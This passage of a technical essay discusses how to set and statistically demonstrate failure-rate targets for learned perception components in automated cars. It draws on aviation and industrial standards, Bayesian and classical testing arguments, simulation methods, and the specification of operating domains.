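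JRC, the European Commission's research service, explains that the footnote's figure comes from aggregated accident data. It therefore doesn't account for the performance of careful, competent drivers or the best available technology, although the rules tell manufacturers to consider both where they have data. The figure also permits many deaths in a large fleet. A million cars driven for 300 hours a year could kill 30 people a year and stay within it. Few car makers would leave a brake design on the road with that record. A talk announced in Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2025*, a conference preview, proposed a target of effectively no incidents across the fleet, because none of the usual criteria matched the field records of mature safety-critical car systems.

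### Better on average, worse for some

All four criteria must account for cases where total harm falls but one group's risk rises. Koopman and Widen give the example of automated cars that kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. They think the public would reject this, especially if the victims belonged to a vulnerable group such as children or road workers. The pedestrians would be harmed for other people's benefit. Koopman and Widen add that the law does not offset harms against lives saved, since a driver who has saved lives is still guilty of killing someone by running a red light.

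Someone who counts every death equally will reply that 900 more people will die if the car is banned, and that these people have as strong a claim as the pedestrians. This is a serious reply if the numbers are known and the choice is between this car and none. A more ambitious version of the argument is that we should accept a higher death rate now to develop safer cars sooner. This version is much weaker, because today's road users would bear a definite risk for a benefit that may never come.

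In practice, developers can usually fix the pedestrian detector instead. A standard could name the groups in advance and require that none of them face more risk than they do with human drivers. This is less demanding than requiring every group to benefit equally. Naming the groups in advance also keeps analysts from dividing road users into a hundred groups afterwards, some of which would look worse off by chance. Waymo already assesses pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists separately from its overall collision rate.

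### Numerical targets in aviation and industry

FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, limits the probability of a failure condition according to the severity of its effects. A major condition, which significantly reduces safety margins, may have an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. The limit is 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous condition, which could kill a small number of people, and 10⁻⁹, or once in a billion flight hours, for a catastrophic one, which normally destroys the aircraft and kills many people. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely. Aviation has used these probability limits since Concorde.

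The International Federation of Airworthiness traces the figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour to a target for the whole aircraft. All of its systems together should cause less than one accident in ten million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour). If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, an equal share for each is 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The FAA warns that its values are not accident-rate goals and that meeting them on paper is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

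IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, uses two measures of failure. For safety functions that have to act no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, it uses the average probability that the function fails when needed. For functions that act more often or all the time, it uses the number of dangerous failures per hour.

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
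|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The scales differ by a factor of 10,000 hours, a little over a year. A function that is called on once a year and fails one time in 1,000 therefore has about one dangerous failure every ten million hours.

Aviation and industry apply these numbers mainly to hardware, whose random failures engineers can measure, and rely on assurance levels for software. Neither approach suits a pedestrian detector well. It makes errors at a measurable rate, as hardware does, but the errors come from its design and recur under the same conditions. A standard for learned components would need to set numerical targets for errors without assuming that they are random.

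### Finding the causes

Before engineers can divide up a target, they need to know what could cause the hazard. In fault tree analysis, they put the hazard at the top and work down to its causes. "The car does not brake for a pedestrian" might have three branches, any of which is enough to cause it: the brakes fail, the computer fails, or the car does not perceive the pedestrian. Engineers add the probabilities of such causes, which is accurate enough when the probabilities are small. When several things must go wrong together, they multiply the probabilities.

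Multiplying the probabilities of separate failures quickly gives very small numbers, and the FAA has rules to limit this. One of its examples combines a failure that has a 2.5 in 10 million chance of occurring during a flight with a hidden fault that has a 4 in 1,000 chance of already being present. The product is exactly 10⁻⁹, but the design is still unacceptable because the FAA wants the chance of the hidden fault to be no more than 1 in 1,000. Multiplying is also valid only if the causes are independent. If the same fog blinds the camera and the laser sensor, the true probability of both failing can be far higher than the product.

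A fault tree can include "the detector misses a pedestrian" as a cause, but it cannot show which pedestrians the detector will miss. The method works best for parts that break in known ways. The JRC guidance describes two ways a system can cause harm without anything breaking. Its specification may be inadequate, for example because nobody thought of a scenario, or the system may be unable to do what the specification requires, for example because its sensors work poorly in some weather. Koopman and Widen mention an example of an inadequate specification: Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in 2018 partly because its software did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

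System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts from how a system is controlled instead of how it fails. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, then draw the system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback. For each command, they ask when it would be unsafe to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon. For example, braking too late for a pedestrian is unsafe, and so is braking for a nonexistent obstacle with a lorry close behind. The analysts then look for ways each case could arise, such as a controller that registers the road as clear because the detector misclassified a person as a signpost.

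STPA would have prompted Uber's engineers to ask what assumptions about where people cross were built into the software. It does not guarantee a correct answer, and it produces no probabilities. It also cannot predict that a network will confuse a particular coat with a particular wall, since nobody designed that behaviour. Analysts can use STPA to find the situations in which a perception error would be dangerous, tests to estimate how often the detector errs in them, and a fault tree to combine the results.

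### From a system target to a component target

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose that a car may fail to respond to a pedestrian in its path at most 10⁻⁷ times per hour. Suppose also that it has a dangerous encounter, meaning one in which it will hit a pedestrian unless it reacts, 10⁻⁴ times per hour, or once in 10,000 hours. The share of encounters in which it may fail is then

10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻³, or 1 in 1,000.

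The car can fail even when its perception system works. It might see the pedestrian but expect her to stop at the kerb, or brake too gently on a wet road. If engineers give perception half of the allowance, it is allowed to cause a failure in 1 encounter in 2,000, and everything else combined is allowed the same number. A team with excellent brakes and a mediocre detector might instead give perception 90%, as long as the shares still add up to the total.

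The tolerable failure rate depends heavily on how often dangerous encounters happen. If the same car moves to a district where they happen once in 100 hours, it can be allowed to fail in only 1 of 100,000 encounters, and its perception in only 1 of 200,000. A detector that just met the target in the suburbs would fail a hundred times too often there. A manufacturer that underestimates the encounter rate gives itself an easier target, so a standard should require evidence for that rate as well as for the detector's performance.

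Favarò and colleagues consider it impossible at present to combine the risks from all the different sources in a whole car into one figure, and they judge several kinds of evidence together instead. This is a good reason not to base approval on such a figure alone, but the calculation for a single hazard is still worth including because it at least shows the assumptions behind a component's target. Whether tests could ever confirm a rate of 1 in 200,000 is a separate problem.

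### Frames, encounters and scenarios

Developers usually measure a detector's performance per video frame, as in Hawkins's requirement to find stop signs in 95% of frames. But the calculation limits failures per encounter, and there is no fixed way to convert one into the other. For example, a camera that records 30 frames per second captures 120 frames in a four-second encounter, and a detector that misses the pedestrian in 5% of frames would miss an average of six of them.

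If the misses are independent, and the car brakes in time unless the detector misses ten frames in a row, the chance of missing any given ten frames is about 1 in 10 trillion. If the detector instead finds 95% of pedestrians in every frame and the other 5% in none, the car fails in 1 encounter in 20, a hundred times the allowance of 1 in 2,000. The outcome also depends on how the rest of the software handles a miss. If it discarded all earlier detections of a pedestrian after a single missed frame, independent misses would cause it to do so at least once in 99.8% of encounters.

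Real errors are much closer to the concentrated case, since consecutive frames are nearly identical and whatever hides a pedestrian in one usually hides her in the next. Averaging over frames also gives more weight to long encounters. If 99 adults each stand in view for 30 seconds, and one child runs out and is visible for 20 frames, a detector running at 30 frames per second that detects every adult but misses the child has missed 1 frame in about 4,500, but 1 person in 100. The requirement should therefore apply to the share of encounters in which the detector recognises the person early enough, and for long enough, for the car to stop.

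Averages over encounters can hide failures too. Suppose that 99% of dangerous encounters happen in daylight and 1% at night. A detector that misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 by day and 1 in 25 by night would still meet the overall limit of 1 in 2,000. The separate target for each scenario that the National Academies committee recommends would prevent this. Engineers can then check the total:

expected deaths per hour = sum over all scenarios of (encounters per hour × chance of failure × chance that a failure kills).

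The last factor accounts for severity. If a collision kills 10% of pedestrians at low speed and 80% at high speed, a miss on the fast road causes eight times as many deaths on average. If encounters are equally common on both roads, the target for the fast road would need to be eight times stricter for both roads to contribute the same number of deaths. The JRC guidance likewise asks manufacturers who estimate risk by simulation to weight scenarios by how often they occur, though it notes that data on the most severe crashes are scarce.

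The EU rules for automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, already vary by scenario. On urban and rural roads, a fully automated vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at walking pace. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle only has to reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. When another vehicle cuts in at a relative speed of 60 km/h, an ordinary automated vehicle must avoid a collision if it has at least 1.64 seconds. The threshold rises to 3.63 seconds for a vehicle with standing passengers, because the rules assume that it brakes more gently. For automated parking, which is limited to 30 km/h, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) removes these allowances and requires the car to avoid any collision with anything in its path.

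These rules specify what the car must do in an encounter but not how reliably it must do it. A car that stops for a dummy pedestrian on the test track has met the requirement once, but the rules don't limit how many times it may fail in the next 10,000 similar encounters.

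## Can testing show that a learned component fails rarely enough?

How much a run of successful tests shows depends on how easily an unacceptable car could have produced the same run by luck.

### Counting tests without a failure

Suppose that a car fails in a share p of dangerous encounters, and that each test is a separate random draw from the encounters it will have in use. The car passes one test with probability 1 − p and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−np) when p is small. Testers choose the probability α, usually 5%, with which they are willing to let a car with failure rate p slip through. They therefore need

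e^(−np) ≤ α, which gives n ≥ −ln(α) ÷ p.

For α = 5%, −ln(α) is almost exactly 3, so the number of failure-free tests needed is three divided by the failure rate the testers want to rule out. This is what "95% confidence" means in classical statistics. It does not mean the car has a 95% probability of being good enough, because that also depends on what people knew about it before the tests.

The same formula works for hours of operation. Applied to the limits in IEC 61508 and the FAA's guidance, it gives these amounts of testing:

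| Target | Failure-free demands | Failure-free hours |
|---|---|---|
| Safety integrity level 1 | 30 | 300,000 |
| Safety integrity level 2 | 300 | 3 million |
| Safety integrity level 3 | 3,000 | 30 million |
| Safety integrity level 4 | 30,000 | 300 million |
| Catastrophic condition in an aircraft (10⁻⁹ per hour) | | 3 billion |

Three billion hours is about 340,000 years. The earlier example allowed a car's perception to fail in 1 in 2,000 dangerous encounters, which would take 6,000 encounters to demonstrate. If the car had to wait for them on the road, at one every 10,000 hours, that would take 60 million hours of driving. Testing in the busier district wouldn't reduce the hours, because the limit there is stricter in the same proportion as encounters are more frequent.

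If the detector fails once during testing, testers need about 4.7 ÷ p tests to support the same claim, and if it fails twice, about 6.3 ÷ p, so a plan for 30,000 tests grows to 47,000 or 63,000. They have to decide in advance how many failures they will accept, because a company that keeps testing until its record looks good enough will pass more bad cars than the 5% error rate implies. If the company retrains the detector after a failure, the result is a new detector, and strictly the count starts again.

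### The NASA, City University and RAND papers

Butler and Finelli worked through these consequences for flight software at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, which implies one failure in about 10 billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see it fail. With 10,000 copies, they would wait an average of 114 years.

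Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to estimate how long a program would take to meet the target if programmers fixed faults as they found them. The program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

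*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it improves reliability less. In the test records of a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold.

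Littlewood and Strigini also calculate what someone with no prior opinion should expect from software that has run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it survives another t hours is t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 50% chance of failing within the next 1,000 hours and only a 1% chance of lasting another 99,000. The gap between this result and a target of a billion hours is far too large for the choice of how to represent "no prior opinion" to matter.

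In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. If the cars' death rate is close to the human rate, measuring it to within 20% would require 8.8 billion miles of driving, with about 96 deaths. The same fleet would need 400 years to drive that far.

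In a thread titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* on a system safety mailing list, a contributor called the 400 years "just silly", since a company could use 100,000 cars instead of 100. Driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would cover 275 million miles in a little over five months and 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but putting 100,000 cars on public roads would already be deployment. The public would bear the risk while the company collected the evidence that the risk was acceptable. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) concedes that measuring safety accurately could be impossible until a great many of these cars are in use.

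Less severe harms are easier to measure. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough. A regulator might then estimate the death rate from the injury rate, using the ratio between them in human crashes. This would be risky because a learned driver could avoid most of the minor collisions that people cause and still fail to see a pedestrian while driving at full speed.

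### Rigour in place of a failure rate

Aviation certifiers give software an assurance level instead of a failure rate because, according to the predecessor of DO-178C, methods for estimating the probability of software errors "do not yield results in which confidence can be placed" to the level required. Littlewood and Strigini, who quote this passage, find the approach unsatisfactory. The aircraft still needs a very low failure probability, but nobody can demonstrate it, so the certifiers accept evidence of good practice that falls far short of demonstrating it.

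Other industries have tried to keep numerical reliability requirements. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing when developers validate software at safety integrity level 4, while recognising that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way. Littlewood and Strigini report a simpler rule in British nuclear guidance, which let nobody claim a failure probability lower than 1 in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. Plant designers who need a lower probability have to add a separate safety mechanism. The limit is strict, but supporting a claim at that level takes about 30,000 tests, which a laboratory can do.

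In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least some cases, so a standard that leaves out failure rates can cause developers to miss opportunities to reduce risk. This argument applies well to learned components. Conventional flight software fails so rarely that testers usually have no failures to count. A pedestrian detector that misses 5% of people fails often enough that testers can measure the rate to within 20% of its value with about 2,000 independent cases.

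A 5% failure rate is measurable because it is so high. The car as a whole must fail far less often, and engineers can only get from one figure to the other by assuming something about the rest of the system, such as that radar will detect the people the camera misses. Butler and Finelli show how much an estimate can depend on such an assumption. If three programs each fail once in a million runs, vote on every output, and make independent errors, together they would fail about once in 100 million hours at one run per second. Without the assumption of independence, the chance of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1%. In the best-known experiment on the question, 27 separately written versions of a program failed together much more often than independence would predict.

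A standard could therefore require a measured error rate for the learned component, which conventional software standards do not. It would still need to require rigorous development and analysis for everything the measurement leaves out.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers usually have some relevant knowledge before testing, such as an analysis of the design or years of experience with a similar product. Bayesian statistics lets them combine this knowledge with test results. The usual method requires a full prior distribution, which specifies how probable each possible failure rate was before the tests. Nobody has such detailed knowledge, and a prior chosen for convenience can distort the result. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that even priors meant to be neutral can introduce a dangerously optimistic bias when there are few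 or no failures.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only one belief, such as confidence θ = 90% that the failure rate p is at most ε = 1 in 100,000. After n tests without a failure, the assessor wants to know how confident to be that p is at most a less demanding limit p₀, such as 1 in 10,000. Many priors are consistent with the stated belief, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence that p is at most p₀.

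That prior is easy to find when there are no failures. If the system is good, the least helpful assumption is that it is only just good, with p = ε, since a better system would have been even more likely to pass. If it is not that good, the worst assumption is that it just misses the limit, with p a hair above p₀, because such a system is unacceptable but passes more easily than any worse one. A good system then passes all n tests with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ and a bad one with probability (1 − p₀)ⁿ. Bayes' rule gives

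confidence that p ≤ p₀ = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p₀)ⁿ].

With θ = 0.9 and n = 10,000, the good system passes with probability 0.905 and the bad one with probability 0.368. If a system passes, the confidence that it is good is 0.814 ÷ (0.814 + 0.037), or about 0.957. Reaching 95% confidence with classical statistics would take 30,000 tests, although the two kinds of confidence mean different things.

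The reduction in testing comes almost entirely from θ, the assessor's confidence before the first test. That confidence was already 90%, and 10,000 successful tests raised it by less than six percentage points.

| Prior confidence θ that p ≤ 1 in 100,000 | Confidence that p ≤ 1 in 10,000 after 10,000 clean tests | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21% | 57,100 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 32,700 |
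| 0.9 | 96% | 8,300 |
| 0.95 | 98% | None |

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, proved a general version that also allows for failures, and applied it to the RAND problem. Suppose a company aims to make cars a hundred times safer than human drivers, and wants to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. With 90% prior confidence that it has met its aim, it needs 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. With 10% prior confidence, it needs 476 million. No number of miles without a death can support a claim stricter than the company's aim, because the assessor stated no belief about death rates below it.

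The most pessimistic prior can differ from one question to another. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the worst case for the probability that a system handles its next demands without failing. In this worst case, the assessor with 90% prior confidence who has seen 10,000 successes can be only about 88% sure that the next 10,000 demands will also succeed. The worst prior for this question puts the bad system's failure rate at about 1 in 12,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. The difference is small here, but Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing a worst-case prior for a different question always errs towards optimism. A standard should therefore state which question the assessor has to answer.

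### What could justify the prior confidence?

Zhao and colleagues suggest that an assessor start with the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to be as good as their makers believed, and then lower that figure somewhat for prudence. Their best candidate for a high θ is a car whose learned driving software is backed by a simple, conventional safety system that engineers can verify in the usual way.

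Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded all n times it was used, and nothing else is known, its probability of succeeding next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), so reaching 90% takes eight successes. In the example above, a success means a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, and demonstrating that by testing takes 300,000 demands without a failure for each product. Testing the new product 30,000 times would be much less work. Relying on past products makes sense only if they already have long records in service and the new product is of the same kind. For a detector with a new architecture and new training data, there is no accepted measure of how similar it is to the previous one.

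Expert analysis could also support θ, but it too has a poor record. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, a talk to other reliability researchers, Strigini (2025) observed that expensive analyses which conclude that accidents are sufficiently improbable are "so often wrong", even without bad faith. Simulation can support θ as well, as long as the developers do not also count the same runs among the n tests.

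A high θ is usually unjustified for a neural network on its own. SMIRK's requirements let its detector miss 7% of nearby pedestrians, so it would be unreasonable to start with 90% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 1 in 100,000. The method suits a complete braking system with well-understood backups better than it suits the network inside it. A standard that allows the method should require the developer to publish the evidence for θ and show the result for lower values of θ. In the table above, lowering θ from 0.9 to 0.5 quadruples the number of tests needed.

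### When the assumptions fail

All these calculations assume that the tests are independent and resemble real use, that the testers correctly recognise failures, and that the system does not change. Each assumption is doubtful for learned components.

Frames from the same video clip are not independent tests. Because errors persist from one frame to the next, 10,000 frames from 100 clips amount to little more than 100 observations. If the component made no errors, the test could then support a claim that it fails at most about 3 times in 100, but not 3 times in 10,000. Counting encounters instead of frames corrects most of this overcounting, though encounters filmed on the same street on the same afternoon may still be too similar to count as independent.

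Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined how a slight doubt about the independence of tests affects an assessor's confidence in a system. They used a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 demands, the target for a backup safety system at the British nuclear plant Sizewell B, and an assessor who allowed a 5% chance that successes tend to follow successes. As tests without failures accumulated, the assessor's confidence first rose, then levelled off, and eventually fell towards zero.

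The fall is logical because a perfect record can mean either that the system is good or that the tests could not expose its failures. Even a good system should fail occasionally in an enormous number of tests, so a long enough perfect record begins to favour the second explanation. In the extreme case, every test effectively repeats the first, and a system that fails on 1 demand in 10,000 has a 99.99% chance of passing any number of them. Salako and Zhao mention tests that are too easy and a checking method that overlooks failures as possible reasons why testing might not reveal failures. Testers can partly rule these out by including cases that the detector is known to fail and checking that the failures appear in the results.

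Wrong labels cause the same problem. The test counts a miss only if a labeler marked the pedestrian in the image. Suppose labelers overlook 1 pedestrian in 1,000, mostly small figures in the dark. The detector may well miss the same ones, and the test would record no failure. The test cannot support a claim much stricter than 1 in 1,000, however many images it contains, unless someone checks the labels another way, such as against a laser scan or the car's later, closer images of the same scene.

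A gap in the test set has a similar effect. If 1 encounter in 1,000 involves something missing from the test set, such as a person lying in the road, the detector could fail in every such encounter and the test would not reveal it. To claim a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, developers would need some other reason to believe that the missing kinds of encounter make up less than 1 in 10,000 of all encounters.

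Developers often change their models. Zhao and colleagues calculate how many more miles a company needs to drive if it updates its software after 69 million miles without a death. If the company is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs none. If it is 99% certain, it needs another 19 million, and if it is 80% certain, it needs 170 million. That is more than the company drove with the first version, because its strong prior confidence applied only to that version. The same figures apply when the same car moves to another city. Retraining can change a network's behaviour on any input, so a developer would need good evidence to claim even 99% certainty.

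### Bounds from test sets and from training

A detector that makes errors in its test needs a different calculation. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far an average can be from its true value. For n independent images, the probability that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). Setting this to 5% gives

t = √(3 ÷ 2n).

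For 10,000 images, t is 0.012, or about 1.2 percentage points. If the detector makes errors on 7% of the images, its true error rate is at most about 8.2%, with 95% confidence. This margin is small enough for comparing detectors but too large for showing that errors are very rare. If a detector made no errors on the 10,000 images, its limit would still be 1.2%, while the failure-free formula would give 0.03%. Hoeffding's inequality is so much looser because it has to hold for any true error rate, and measured error rates vary much more when the true rate is near 50% than when it is near zero. Shrinking its margin to 1 in 10,000 would take 150 million images. A standard should therefore require exact binomial limits, which are valid for any number of errors and much tighter when errors are rare.

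The bound also assumes that nobody used the test images to choose the detector. Suppose developers train 100 candidates, test them all on the same 10,000 images and pick the best, which may have done well by luck. To be safe, the bound has to hold for all 100 at once, which adds the logarithm of 100 to the 3 in the formula and raises the margin to 1.9 percentage points. The separate verification set in Hawkins's stop-sign example avoids this problem.

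Generalisation bounds extend this idea to the training data. Tight enough bounds would let developers guarantee a network's error rate without setting any images aside. But training in effect chooses among all the networks the weights could describe. A small network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings. The natural logarithm of that number is about 22 million, so with 10,000 training images the margin is more than 3,000 percentage points. An error rate cannot exceed 100%, so the bound provides no information. Developers would need about 74 billion images to reduce the margin to 1.2 points.

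Researchers have found far tighter versions, for example by giving less weight to networks that differ greatly from a chosen starting point, or by showing that the trained network can be compressed. Some of these give meaningful limits for real image classifiers. But for a large network, a fresh test set usually gives a much tighter limit and is easier to explain to an assessor. Training bounds also assume that the images in use come from the same source as the training images, so they don't cover distribution shift. They help explain why networks work on new data, but a standard has no reason to accept them in place of a test.

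### Simulating rare failures

Butler and Finelli make one exception to their pessimism, for systems that rarely receive inputs in operation but can be tested quickly on each one. A short test of such a system can cover centuries of operation. In their example, a flight control computer that handles ten inputs per second would need more than a million years of testing, while a system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test on each would need 16 days.

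Emergency braking partly fits this description. A car may drive for 10,000 hours between dangerous encounters, but a simulator can skip those hours. At ten seconds each, the 6,000 encounters in the earlier example would take about 17 hours to simulate. Ghost braking doesn't fit, because it can happen at any moment of ordinary driving, so a simulator can't skip any of the hours. Developers can collect those hours in shadow mode, in which the detector runs in a car without controlling it.

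Testers can also use simulation to concentrate on the encounters in which failures are most likely. Suppose a child runs out from behind a van in 1 dangerous encounter in 10,000, and the car fails to stop in 5% of those cases. These cases contribute 1 failure per 200,000 dangerous encounters. Testers who sampled encounters at their natural frequency would need about 19 million of them to measure that contribution to within 20%. If they simulate only the child and the van, they need about 1,900 runs, and can then multiply the failure rate they measure by 1 in 10,000. In importance sampling, the general form of this method, testers simulate dangerous conditions more often than they really happen and reduce the weight of each failure in proportion.

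When failures are rare even in dangerous conditions, testers can use a related method that works in stages. They first find the runs in which the car comes within two metres of the child, then restart from those and find the ones in which it comes within half a metre, and so on until it hits her. If there are four stages and one run in ten reaches the end of each, the chance of a collision is 1 in 10,000, but the testers never have to wait for an event rarer than 1 in 10.

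These methods reduce sampling error but do not correct errors in the simulator. A network may respond to a rendered coat differently from a real one. If the simulated miss rate is half the real one, running ten times as many simulations will make the estimate more precise, but it will still be half the real rate. By 2020, Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and simulated more than 10 billion, according to Zhao and colleagues. The simulated distance is 36 times the RAND distance, but it would provide that much evidence only if a simulated mile were as good as a real one. The frequency of the child and the van also has to come from real traffic, and an error in that frequency will cause an error in the result.

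Developers can check a simulator by reproducing real scenes in it and comparing the failure rates, but only for failures common enough to observe in both. For rarer failures, they have to assume that the simulator still matches reality. Butler and Finelli's objection to extrapolation applies here, since there is little reason to believe that a model that is accurate for moderate failure rates is also accurate for extremely low ones. The assumption is easier to accept for braking distances, which follow well-known physics, than for how a camera network interprets images of fog. A standard could accept simulated evidence for braking and for perception separately, and only over the range in which developers have compared the simulator with reality.

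### Measuring each situation separately

If a standard sets a separate target for each scenario, testers need to measure the failure rate in each one. To combine these into an overall failure rate, they also need to know how often each scenario occurs, which reliability engineers call the operational profile. If a car moves to a foggier city, its developers can recalculate the overall rate from the existing results, provided the rate within each scenario stays the same.

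*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) presents a method of this kind, developed at the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS. For each situation, the method counts the component's successes and failures and assigns part of the total belief to "uncertain". That part is large when there are few observations and shrinks as they accumulate. If it is unclear which situation the car is in, the method divides each observation among the possible situations by probability, so a miss when rain is 80% likely counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain.

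Herd and colleagues tried the method on a recent object detector, using 10,000 labelled images from American roads. Across all conditions, the detector found 16,101 people and missed 8,549.

| Situation | People in the images | Estimated share found | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions together | 24,650 | 65% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 65% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 58% | 0.005 |
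| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 25% | 0.083 |

The overall figure of 65% looks very certain, but it doesn't show that the detector found only 5 of 22 people in fog. Herd and colleagues combined the separate results into a new overall estimate, which was also 65% but had about 21 times as much uncertainty.

The foggy result is already stronger evidence than they suggest by treating it mainly as a reason to collect more data or keep the car out of fog. The detector found 5 of 22 people, and an exact 95% interval for that rate runs from about 8% to 45%, well below the share found in clear daylight. This calculation treats each person as an independent test, so the interval would be wider if the 22 people appeared in only a few images. The method suitably avoids an extreme estimate when there is only one observation. The detector missed the only truck in fog at night, and the method estimated a detection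 rate of 33% instead of zero.

Herd and colleagues recognise that none of these figures is a safety result. In these figures, a distant person half hidden by a car counts as much as one directly in front of the bumper. The experiment shows that the method can find a weakness that doesn't show up in an average, which is much easier than showing that a good detector almost never fails.

Dividing the tests also makes that second task harder. Hawkins's stop-sign example has up to 1,728 combinations of conditions. To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 in each of them, developers would need 3,000 tests without a failure per combination, or about 5 million in total. To have 95% confidence that all the results are correct at once, they would need about 18 million. They could avoid most of these tests by allowing higher failure rates in rare conditions, which add little to the overall risk. But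 someone who walks home in the fog every evening would then face a much less reliable detector. A standard could set a maximum failure rate for every situation, and a stricter one for the situations that contribute most of the risk.

Herd and colleagues also note that each condition developers add multiplies the number of situations, so most situations would soon contain hardly any data. Fewer, broader situations would again mix easy and hard cases, and a kind of encounter that nobody has thought of would still have zero weight in the total.

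## How should operating conditions and training data be specified?

Testers can measure each situation separately only if someone has listed the situations. Developers should start by describing the operating domain in terms that a machine can check. For example, they could replace "clear daytime weather," which a car cannot test, with the conditions that the sun is at least 40 degrees above the horizon and the car's rain sensor is dry.

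### Writing the operating domain

Each condition needs a quantity, a permitted range and a way to measure that quantity during operation. The measurement is easy to overlook. For example, a car may have no sensor that detects ice ahead of it, so its developers might replace the condition "no ice on the road" with an air temperature above 4°C. This rules out many safe roads but requires only a thermometer.

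EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) is the final report of MLEAP, a two-year project that the regulator commissioned from Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. It separates the operating conditions for the whole system from a more detailed set for the learned component. For example, dirt on the lens may affect a neural network that processes camera images but makes no difference to the brakes. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes processes for writing both sets. The distinction comes from an EASA concept paper, which the agency describes as a first set of usable objectives and not yet definitive guidance. EASA has since put a third issue out for consultation.

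One of MLEAP's examples shows how precise an operating domain can be. ACAS Xu tells a drone which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. It normally looks up the answer in tables with 600 million entries, which take up 2 gigabytes, so engineers have trained small neural networks to replace them. The domain consists of seven quantities:

| Quantity | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Distance to the other aircraft | 0 to 60,760 feet |
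| Direction of the other aircraft | −180° to 180° |
| Heading of the other aircraft relative to the drone's | −180° to 180° |
| Speed of the drone | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
| Speed of the other aircraft | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |
| Time until the two are no longer safely separated in height | Nine values from 0 to 100 seconds |
| Previous instruction | Five turn rates, from 3° per second one way to 3° per second the other |

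A few lines of ordinary code can check whether an input lies in this domain, but not whether it is accurate. If the drone's sensors measure the distance incorrectly, the network can receive an input that is within the domain but doesn't match the drone's actual situation.

MLEAP also studied a network that finds damage in photographs of aircraft. Its domain was "all pictures of airframe structures in acceptable lighting and blur conditions", with no figures for what was acceptable. The photographs were taken indoors and outdoors, but nobody had tagged them by setting, so no one could have shown that the data covered both settings or measured the network's errors in each.

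### From conditions to data

Road vehicle developers usually break the operating domain into scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing. Pai and Escorihuela (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, propose starting instead from the parameters that define the domain and the kinds of data the component can encounter. Developers can use scenarios to work out why an error would be dangerous, and so how rare it must be, and can use the parameters to decide what to vary when collecting data. A standard could require them to give the parameter ranges for every scenario.

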